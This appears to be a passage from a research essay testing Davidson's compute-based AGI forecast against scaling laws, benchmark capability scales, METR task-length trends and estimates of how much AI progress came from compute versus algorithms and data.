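Davidson's count of failures is still correct, because the same score means Fable 5.2 fell short of a paid professional on most of the projects. Remote freelance work is also only part of what his definition of AGI covers.

Other measures show the same acceleration. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index. The top score on that index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the log-perplexity figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. It fell by about 0.022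 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A single company's code is a narrow test, but pretraining is the part of AI development that Davidson's unit ought to track best. If larger training runs caused the acceleration, they will eventually appear in the count, but improvements from better methods won't.

The formula's estimate depends on how fast the largest training run grows. At 162 trials a year, the comparison with research gives a 1.4% chance that AGI will arrive in the coming year, about three times the annual chance that the cautious path implied in 2020. The formula doesn't account for how capable the resulting systems are, so the estimate would be the same if that compute had produced much worse ones.

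Davidson left capabilities out on purpose because he set out to build a prior, but the omission matters more now. Moving from 5.1% to even odds of AGI by 2036 requires evidence that is about 19 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by then as in one where it doesn't. It is much easier to argue that recent systems provide such evidence, after they went from failing almost every freelance project to completing two in five within about a year, than it was to argue this about GPT-3 in 2021.

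### Other forecasts that used compute

Cotra's 2020 report, *Biological Anchors*, is the forecast most similar to Davidson's compute forecast. She estimated how much computation AGI would take, using brains and evolution as guides, and how soon developers could afford it. Her central date for AGI was in the 2050s. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and concluded that its structure had held up well but one of its inputs had not.

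That input was algorithmic progress. Cotra, and Davidson in a 2023 model that built on hers, expected methods to become 1.3 times as efficient each year. A report card that John Crox published in 2025, with figures from Epoch AI, put the real rate at 3.0. Together with growth in physical compute, this made effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold they had expected. When Crox ran Davidson's 2023 model with the new figures, the date for AGI came out as 2030. (His figure for physical compute was 3.6-fold a year, lower than the fivefold growth Epoch AI now reports for leading language models, so a current version would probably come out earlier still.)

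Cotra had taken her rate mainly from the OpenAI analysis of ImageNet, then adjusted it towards slower progress. She acknowledged spending less time on this input than on any other. Alexander explains that later research found the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, such as ImageNet, and hard ones.

Davidson took his figure of five doublings of compute for one doubling of research from the same analysis, but correcting it has the opposite effect on his estimate. If methods improve threefold a year while total research grows by 11%, one doubling of research is worth about ten doublings of compute. A 1% increase in compute is then worth half as much, and the 7.4% from the middle path falls to 4.8%. The effects differ because Cotra adds faster algorithms to the growth of compute, which brings AGI closer, while Davidson's count has no separate term for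 them, so they only reduce the importance of compute. The number of AI researchers has probably grown by more than 11% a year recently, which would make the fall smaller but not reverse it.

Because AGI has not arrived, Alexander can only compare Cotra's date with what other forecasters now believe. This weakens his verdict, since a corrected date of 2030 looks good partly because it matches current opinion. His criticism of her uncertainty is better supported. She gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast, and he cites the researcher Marius Hobbhahn's explanation that she had entered key quantities as single numbers instead of ranges.

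Other forecasters also underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that AI experts expected too little and that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, did worse. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were also too slow, although he correctly predicted that pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computation when answering, and better software around the models would keep delivering gains. Davidson's count leaves out the last two.

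The most aggressive current forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Its model is still partly a compute forecast. The group estimates how much effective compute, a measure that includes algorithmic progress, is needed for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They extrapolate that requirement from what present systems do, such as how much they speed up programmers, which is evidence that Davidson excluded.

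In November 2026 the group moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a milestone close to Davidson's definition of AGI. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. The group calculated that AI's contribution had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even in the group's most aggressive forecast from three months earlier, a speedup that large had less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

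This relies heavily on one estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere between 1.3-fold and threefold. The group has also erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario against its first year and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Still, several of the simpler extrapolations in the November update also point to 2027 or 2028. One of them, a newer model by Davidson himself, predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI research can accelerate itself through better software alone, which would require no increase in the largest training run.

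## Does each 1% of compute buy the same amount of progress?

Using Davidson's unit means assuming that every 1% increase in the largest training run advances AI technology by the same percentage. AI researchers have several partial measures of progress, and whether the assumption holds depends on which one they use.

### Error in predicting text

Pretraining makes a language model better at predicting the next token, so its prediction error is the most direct measure of what pretraining achieves. The model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a long text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a 10% chance would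 have a loss of 2.3.

Kaplan and colleagues fitted their measurements with a power law:

loss = (constant / C)^0.05

C is the compute used to train a model of the best size on enough text. A 1% increase in compute multiplies the loss by 1.01^−0.05, which cuts it by 0.05%. Doubling the compute cuts it by 3.4%, and a tenfold increase cuts it by 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute, or 1,393 compute trials.

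These percentages are the same at every scale, so the law fits Davidson's claim. If the level of AI technology, A, is one divided by the loss, then A grows as C^0.05, which has the same form as his A = k × C^m. But the law doesn't determine his φ, which depends on how A is defined. An exponent of 0.05 implies that φ is −19, while defining A as the square of one divided by the loss would give −9.

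The 2020 paper recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) concluded, after training over 400 models, that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. It traced part of the earlier mistake to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the parameter adjustments changes during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, which made training on less text look less effective than it is.

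"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" compares Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, even though the two used about the same compute and so are treated as equal in Davidson's count.

### An error that compute can't remove

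Under the 2020 formula, the loss would fall toward zero as compute grew. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curve must flatten somewhere. Even with unlimited training, a model could not always predict which word a writer will choose when several would do. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore added a constant to their formula, the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have. The rest of the loss comes from the model's limited size and the limited amount of training text.

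Their published numbers contained an error of their own. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of the paper's charts and fitted the formula again. The original margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The fitting program had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. The corrected formula, with N for parameters and D for tokens, is:

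loss = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

For Chinchilla this gives a loss of about 1.97, of which more compute could remove only 0.16. Suppose a developer now increases compute tenfold, three times over, and divides each increase evenly between model size and text:

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Cut in total loss | Cut in the removable part |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 times | 2.7% | 34% |
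| From 10 to 100 times | 1.8% | 34% |
| From 100 to 1,000 times | 1.2% | 34% |

Under the 2020 law, every row would show an 11% cut in total loss. If part of the loss is irreducible, equal percentage increases in compute cut the total by smaller and smaller percentages, but each 1% increase still removes about 0.18% of the remaining reducible loss. Davidson's claim therefore holds if progress means closing the gap to a perfect predictor.

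Nobody can observe a perfect predictor, so researchers infer its loss from the shape of the curve. The two versions of the formula give different values for this irreducible loss. The original fit put it at 1.69, which would leave Chinchilla with 0.23 of removable loss instead of 0.16.

The formula is also less reliable outside the range of the data it was fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the full set of Chinchilla experiments well. But when the researchers fitted it only to the smaller runs, it predicted runs up to 50 times larger poorly, and its predictions got worse as the gap widened. A factor of 50 is 393 compute trials, about half the number between GPT-3 and Grok 4. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, treats scaling laws as local descriptions because different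 experiments give different slopes.

OpenAI's recently published losses show the sharp acceleration that Cotra and Denain analysed, but OpenAI plotted them against dates, so they don't show whether each 1% of compute yields the same amount of progress. A steeper fall could come from more compute, better methods or both. Raschka would still like to see the same losses plotted against training compute.

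### Benchmark scores

Most people care less about a model's loss than about what it can do. On a typical benchmark, the score follows an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. It stays near the bottom while almost every question is too hard, climbs quickly as the model becomes able to answer many of them, and flattens when only the hardest remain.

The usual formula for an S-shaped curve uses odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute multiplies a model's odds by 7.4. A model that starts at 5% would then score 28%, 74%, 96% and 99% after successive tenfold increases. The second of these adds 46 percentage points and the fourth adds only about four, though each consists of about 231 successive 1% increases. Progress measured by the score is therefore very unequal, even though the formula assumes that every 1% increase multiplies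 the odds by the same amount.

On a real benchmark with four options per question, random guessing scores about 25%, and mistakes in the answer key can hold the best possible score below 100%. The steepness of the middle of the curve depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. A slowdown near the top therefore reflects the test more than the returns to compute.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research on how compute relates to benchmark scores. Owen (2024) found that a language model's score is moderately predictable from its training compute, but hard to predict before the steep part of the curve of score against compute begins. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) explained much of the variation in scores with a handful of underlying abilities, which increase linearly with the logarithm of compute within certain model families.

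Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) pointed out that predictability also depends on how researchers score the answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and earns a mark only if all ten are right. If the model's accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 90% to 95%, its score on the whole problem rises from 11% to 35% to 60%. The same improvement looks more abrupt when researchers score whole problems instead of individual steps.

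Training compute tracks performance much less closely between model families than within them. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, used around a fifth of the training compute, and performed about as well. If performance depended only on training compute, GPT-5 should have been about 162 increases of 1% behind Grok 4.

### One scale for many benchmarks

No single benchmark works for long, since the best models soon reach the top of it. Ho and colleagues dealt with this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and assumed that:

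score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

S is the S-curve. Each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers find the values that best reproduce all the scores together. If some models took both an easy benchmark and a hard one, their results link the two, so the researchers can compare models that never took the same benchmark. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, and the researchers set them using WinoGrande, a benchmark of everyday reasoning.

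On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

The fit uses no information about dates or compute, which makes the next result more interesting. When Ho and colleagues plotted capability against the logarithm of training compute, the points fell roughly along a straight line. They modelled this as:

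capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The slope, k, measures how much capability a given percentage increase in compute adds. The other term, b, represents the quality of the methods. To separate the two, the researchers estimated k within families of Meta's LLaMA models, whose members share the same methods and data but differ in size. The average slope across three families was 0.168. At that slope, a 1% increase in compute adds 0.0017 units of capability and a tenfold increase adds 0.39, whatever the starting scale. This matches Davidson's claim if capability is the logarithm of his A.

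By the same slope, the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would have taken 28 times as much compute if nothing else had changed. GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, so other improvements must account for the whole gain.

Ho and colleagues then used the slope from each family to estimate algorithmic progress:

| Family used to estimate the slope | Slope, k | Yearly gain in efficiency | 95% interval |
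|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

The average slope gives a sixfold efficiency gain. The estimates differ so much because the slope, k, affects the calculation twice. Suppose capability rises by 0.55 units in a year while compute grows fivefold. If k is 0.20, compute accounts for 0.32 units and better methods for the other 0.23. If k is 0.12, compute accounts for only 0.19 and better methods for 0.36. Each unit of capability also corresponds to a larger multiple of compute when k is low, since the efficiency gain is e raised to the power of (units from better methods / k). The same record of progress therefore implies a gain of about threefold if k is 0.20 and nearly twentyfold if k is 0.12.

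This study is some of the best evidence for Davidson's claim, but the evidence is weaker than the formula makes it seem. Each family contained only four models, and Ho and colleagues assumed a linear relationship within each family, which they warn might be wrong. Better methods might also raise the slope, so that a 1% increase at 10²⁵ FLOP produces more progress than one at 10²¹ did, but they didn't have enough data to test this. They also estimated a slope of 0.22 from all the models together, which is probably too high because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods.

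A single number also leaves out differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their capability predicted and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. The same percentage increase in compute may therefore improve different abilities at different laboratories.

### Longer tasks

METR's measure is easier to picture. It is how long skilled people take to do tasks, mostly in software, that an AI agent completes half the time. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this length rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 to around three hours for GPT-5, a 5,400-fold increase. According to METR (2026), it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

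If the largest training run grew fivefold a year over the same period, each doubling of task length came with about 94 increases of 1% in compute. The shape of this trend on a chart with the logarithm of compute on the horizontal axis depends on the vertical axis. If the vertical axis shows task length in minutes, each 1% of compute adds more than the last and the curve bends steeply upward, because the first doubling after GPT-2 adds two seconds and the first after GPT-5 adds three hours. If it shows the logarithm of task length, each 1% adds the same amount and the line is straight. Both charts show the same measurements, so we can't use them to determine whether going from one hour to two is as big an advance as going from a week to two weeks.

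The straight line also reflects everything else that improved along with compute. Two of Ho and colleagues' results can be combined to isolate the effect of compute. Capability on their scale predicts the logarithm of task length well (R² = 0.85), and each additional unit multiplies the length by about 40. With the average slope of 0.168, 1% more compute lengthens tasks by about 0.6%, and ten times the compute makes them about four times as long. Using the slopes of individual families, ten times the compute makes tasks 2.8 to 5.5 times as long.

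Progress has recently been faster. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the task length newer models can handle doubles about every three and a half months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. Unless compute has accelerated just as much, each 1% now comes with about twice the percentage gain in task length that it used to. This estimate is uncertain because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the length of the rest. METR also found that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks.

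Agents may also be managing longer tasks because developers let them use more computation on each attempt, which Davidson's unit doesn't count. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that this is probably not the main cause.

Progress has not sped up on every measure. Epoch AI found no acceleration in an index based on WeirdML, a programming benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such tight limits. If so, the faster progress on other measures partly reflects what developers chose to train for.

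### Are the returns poor?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this kind of scaling is very inefficient. Halving the loss takes a million times as much compute under the 2020 scaling law, and a thousandfold increase in compute lowers Chinchilla's total loss by less than 6% under the corrected Chinchilla formula.

This is compatible with Davidson's claim, because if each 1% increase in compute brings equal progress, each additional operation brings less progress than the one before. Davidson and Ord can agree on how progress depends on compute and still disagree about whether the next increase is worth paying for.

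The usual reply to Ord is that small falls in loss can bring large practical gains. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team takes this view, according to a summary by the software company Weights & Biases. A model can predict unfamiliar text well only if it has found structure in the world the text describes, so a slightly better predictor may be much more useful. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that other techniques mostly make use of intelligence that pretraining has already produced, and proposes loss as a common measure for comparing developers.

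His figures show how small the differences in loss can be. On OpenAI's test text, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). That model's loss was only about a sixth lower than GPT-4's. The ten-step problem shows one way a small difference in loss can produce a large difference in ability, since modest improvements at each step combine into a large improvement on the whole problem.

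The reply is a weak guide to the future, though. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. People can see that a small fall in loss was valuable after it happens, but they can't yet predict what the next one will bring. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but without a formula that connects loss to capabilities.

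Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes models useful. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and he attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to training after pretraining and to reasoning. That comparison may be slightly unfair, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token can stay level even when the model has improved. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that the sample of test text was small.

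In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much models improve without a change in loss. He studied open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with equal loss, scores on Epoch AI's capability index, a continuation of the Rosetta Stone scale, rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best open-weight reasoning models (95% interval 35% to 75%). So about half of the improvement happened without any change in loss. He isn't sure that this holds for the leading private models.

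Ord seems right that loss responds very weakly to compute, but his critics also seem right that this is a poor guide to practical value. The harder problem is converting loss into practical value, which Epoch AI attempted in a 2023 forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. The forecast relies on an estimate of how much text a judge would have to read to tell a model's work from a human expert's. For an ideal judge, the removable loss is the average evidence each token of human writing gives that a human, not the model, wrote it. If the removable loss halves, the judge therefore needs twice as much text. By the corrected formula, ten times the compute multiplies the text needed by about 1.5.

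Epoch AI guessed that a transformative model would have to remain indistinguishable for between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, based on the length of scientific papers. Because length grows so slowly with compute, that hundredfold range corresponds to more than 11 orders of magnitude of compute, or over 2,600 trials. Even with an accurate scaling law, a forecaster would be nearly as uncertain as Davidson was at the start.

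### Equal progress is not an equal chance

The measures give different answers about what a compute trial buys:

| Measure | Effect of 1% more compute | Equal at every scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 0.014% lower at Chinchilla's size | No, it shrinks |
| Removable loss | 0.18% lower | Roughly, within the range of the data |
| Benchmark score, in the example above | 0.04 points at a score of 5%, 0.22 at 50% | No |
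| Rosetta Stone capability | 0.0017 units higher | Yes, but the model assumes it |
| Task length | About 0.6% longer | In percentages, but not in minutes |

Davidson's claim about equal progress is reasonable when progress is measured by removable loss, combined capability or the percentage growth of task length, at least over the range researchers have studied and with methods held constant. It fails for total loss and raw benchmark scores.

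Even if every 1% increase in compute adds the same amount of capability, some increases may be more likely than others to produce AGI. Suppose AGI arrives when capability reaches a particular value on the Rosetta Stone scale. If a forecaster learned that this value was probably about 4, they should assign a much higher chance of AGI to the increases that bring capability near 4 than to the rest.

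There may also be no such value. AGI in Davidson's sense must do virtually any cognitive task, so a model's weakest abilities matter most. An average over 38 benchmarks can keep rising while the model makes no progress on a necessary ability that nobody has tested. Nobody has built AGI, so charts of loss, scores or task length contain no successes from which to estimate the chance of reaching it.

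In the same 2023 forecast, Epoch AI instead assumed that the chance of transformative AI arriving in a given year grows as compute to the power of 0.3. It used this assumption to adjust for the fact that transformative AI had not yet arrived. A year of training at 10²⁵ FLOP then counts four times as much as a year at 10²³. Each year without transformative AI also counts as a failure, even if the largest training run doesn't grow. Davidson would count 463 trials for the growth from 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, but none for years without growth. Epoch AI chose the 0.3 to make its adjustment smooth and did not measure it. Both assumptions are consistent with the same scaling laws, so we can't use the laws to decide which is right.

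## How much past progress came from compute, and how much from algorithms and data?

Researchers who find equal returns to each 1% increase in compute find them for a fixed set of methods. But Davidson's premise covers the whole period in which developers changed their methods while also enlarging their training runs. Estimates of compute's share of the progress in language models range from about a third to about four fifths.

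### Dividing a gain

Suppose two models come out in the same year and were trained with the same methods. One used 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 50 on some scale, and the other used 10²⁵ FLOP and scores 60, so ten times the compute adds ten points. A year later, a third model also uses 10²⁵ FLOP but scores 64.8. The extra 4.8 points must come from better methods, because the compute is the same. Gaining those points through compute alone would have taken 10^0.48, or about three times, as much of it, so methods have become about three times as efficient.

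With hundreds of models, researchers do the same thing by fitting a formula:

performance = a × ln(compute) + b × date + constant

The yearly gain in efficiency is then e^(b/a).

Now suppose the leading developers also use five times as much compute in the second year. That is worth another 7.0 points, so the total gain is 11.8 points, of which 59% comes from compute and 41% from better methods. The shares can also be calculated directly from the growth rates:

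ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln 3) = 1.61 / 2.71 = 59%

In Davidson's units, the year contains 162 compute trials, each a 1% increase in the largest training run. Improved methods are equivalent to another 110 trials, which he doesn't count.

We use logarithms because the two gains multiply: 5 times from compute and 3 times from methods make effective compute 15 times as large. On an ordinary scale, the split would depend on which gain we counted first. If we count compute first, it raises the total from 1 to 5, methods raise it from 5 to 15, and methods account for 71% of the increase. If we count methods first, they raise the total from 1 to 3, compute raises it from 3 to 15, and methods account for 14%.

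In this formula, b includes the effect of everything apart from compute that changed over time, including algorithms, better training text and test questions that leaked into that text. If every developer had raised compute by the same percentage every year, the date and the logarithm of compute would have risen in lockstep, and no statistical method could have separated their effects. The fit therefore depends on models that are off the trend, which are small models trained late and large ones trained early. Even then, the developers with the most chips may also employ the best researchers, in which case the fit attributes the effect of their skill to compute.

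### Chess, weather and oil

Neil Thompson of MIT and his colleagues compared performance with the computing power used in five fields with a longer history than language models: chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In all five, computing power statistically accounted for a large part of the improvement, and steady improvement required exponential growth in computing power. This is roughly the pattern that must hold for Davidson's percentages to measure progress.

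The evidence is also only correlational. Over the same decades that machines got faster, chess programmers developed better search methods and weather forecasters got more observations. An analysis that includes only computing power will credit it with some of the gains from these other improvements. These are also fields where people already expected computing to matter. Much of the computation in chess and weather forecasting goes into choosing a move or running a simulation, which in AI would count as inference. The evidence therefore supports Sutton's broad claim about computation better than it supports a claim about the largest training run.

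OpenAI's ImageNet analysis has the opposite limitation, since it shows how fast methods improved but not how much of the total progress they supplied.

### The first estimate for language models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, WikiText and Penn Treebank. They fitted scaling laws with extra terms for improvement over time. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. They concluded that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than these efficiency gains.

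Over the whole period, efficiency improved about 22,000-fold, while compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 62% of the combined gain and better methods for 38%.

The benchmark data were noisy, and the 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months. Over ten years, a halving time of 14 months would make methods 380 times as efficient, while one of 5 months would make them 17 million times as efficient. Compute's share of the progress would be 73% in the first case and 49% in the second.

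The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this estimate with two others. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, a halving time of six months. A study of the prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, found about threefold a year, or seven and a half months. The agreement is encouraging, but a statistical fit to prediction error, an executive's guess and an inference from prices don't measure quite the same thing. The difference between six months and eight also compounds, and over ten years the shorter halving time gives 32 times the efficiency gain.

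A more serious problem is that compute and efficiency are correlated across models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this could cut the measured algorithmic progress by about a factor of ten. Reducing the gain to 2,200-fold would raise compute's share only from 62% to 68%, because a factor of ten is small compared with eleven orders of magnitude of total progress. The correction matters more for extrapolating the yearly rate.

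### Methods that work better at scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small modern transformer and replaced its newer components with older ones, such as the optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters) or the method for encoding word order. Then they measured how much more compute the older version needed to reach the same loss.

Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and the common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. The improvements also overlapped, so the modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the design before it, compared with 21.7 times if the individual gains are multiplied together. Including other people's estimates for improvements the team hadn't tested, such as better data, brought the total to about 76 times, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

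Their proposed explanation is that some methods work better with more compute. Before the transformer appeared in 2017, a common design for language models was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads tokens in order and keeps a running memory of them. A transformer can use all the earlier tokens directly. They trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. By contrast, a transformer with the newer components kept about the same advantage over an early transformer at every size they tested.

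Extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the typical scale of a notable model in 2023, their results give this breakdown:

| Change in method | Gain in efficiency | Share of the gain, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The 2024 estimate is still 6.5 times this total, and the gap may be due to better data, many small improvements or an error in the extrapolation.

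That extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million, so the figures for 2023 depend on slopes measured on networks thousands of times smaller than Chinchilla. A small error in the LSTM's slope becomes a large one when extrapolated over several orders of magnitude, although the two big changes still accounted for most of the gain when the team varied the difference in slopes by 25%. Few people have tried to scale LSTMs well, and better tuning might narrow the gap. The Chinchilla figure also depends on developers having followed the 2020 recipe until the 2022 one replaced it, and for many models nobody knows whether they did.

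If the main result is right, progress can't be divided neatly into 59% and 41%, because part of the gain depends on both inputs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the new methods together might be worth only a factor of 20. The remaining factor of 168 appeared only because developers used the methods in much larger runs. If compute grows by seven orders of magnitude, about 67% of the progress then comes from compute alone, 12% from better methods at small scale and 21% from the combination. A supporter of Davidson's premise could reasonably attribute some of that 21% to compute, since it required larger runs, but it also required the transformer.

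The size of the overlap depends on the baseline. Suppose developers had stopped inventing anything after adopting transformers with a mixture of experts, and had only enlarged them at the usual rate of 4.1-fold a year. The methods would show no progress over other transformers, but would appear to become 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs. Anyone using LSTMs as the baseline would credit algorithms with about a quarter of the progress, even though no algorithm had improved.

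Davidson (2026) thinks this distortion is usually small in practice. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. The company could also use the new methods to train a smaller model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient at constant scale. The two answers are close because the baseline is only a year old and compute has only tripled. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare their methods every few months, which would make the difference even smaller. That is a good reason to trust a company's internal figures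 more than estimates that go back to 2012, but companies don't publish the comparison he describes.

The switch from LSTMs to transformers causes a different difficulty for measuring progress in 1% increases. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage at the scale of 2017 models was about 77-fold, equivalent to 437 successive 1% increases in compute. Davidson's count includes none of this gain. The switch also changed the effect of later increases. Based on the growth rates in the LSTM comparison, 1% more compute helped a transformer about as much as 1.35% more would have helped an LSTM. In Davidson's equation, this is a rise in φ, the exponent that has to stay constant from 1956 until AGI for all trials to be equal. So his rule may describe the periods before and after 2017 fairly well, but with a different value per trial in each period.

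### Is there a secret sauce?

Developers also keep some methods to themselves. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates progress into training compute, algorithmic improvements shared across the industry, and advantages specific to individual developers. It attributes most of the advance at the frontier to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold, while shared improvements raised efficiency 7.5-fold. Some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability.

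These findings support Davidson's premise at the frontier but undermine it below the frontier. According to the study, leading developers got ahead mainly by training with more compute, and they seem unlikely to stay ahead without it. Below the frontier, a developer with good private methods can use a much smaller and cheaper model to reach a capability that others already have. A factor of 61 in compute is 413 compute trials, so two developers that far apart on Davidson's scale could have equally capable models.

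The study's estimate of compute's share is probably a little too high, for the same reason as other correlational estimates. If a developer makes a secret discovery just as it buys more chips, the discovery's effect will look like an effect of compute unless the analysis can separate the two. Including an average advantage for each developer removes only some of this bias, because developers' secrets change over time.

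Taking logarithms of the growth figures in each estimate gives the following shares:

| Estimate | Growth in compute | Growth in efficiency | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 10 million-fold | 22,000-fold | 62% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 10 million-fold | 3,360-fold | 67% |
| *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* | nearly 5,000-fold | 7.5-fold, shared methods only | 81% |
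| Bengio and colleagues, per year | 5-fold | 2-fold to 6-fold | 47% to 70% |
| Rosetta Stone study, per year | 5-fold | 4-fold to 20-fold | 35% to 54% |

The last row combines that study's three estimates with Epoch AI's trend in training compute. In most of the table, compute accounts for more than half of progress, which fits a moderate version of the premise, in which compute is the largest single input. No row comes near 100%, the share implied by Davidson's equation for A, which leaves out every other input.

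### Data as a third input

Bengio and colleagues list data as a driver of progress separate from compute and algorithms. The compute figure already reflects the amount of data, since training on twice as many tokens takes twice as many operations, but it doesn't reflect the data's quality. Training on a trillion tokens of carefully chosen text takes the same compute as training on a trillion tokens of advertisements and duplicated pages, but produces a better model.

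When performance is fitted to compute and date, the date term includes gains from better data, because better data raises performance without raising compute. Researchers usually call the whole date term algorithmic progress. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), for example, combines algorithms and data in a single coefficient that multiplies a model's pretraining compute. Combining them doesn't harm predictions of how good the next model will be, provided both keep improving at their past rates, but it misleads anyone who wants to know why models improved.

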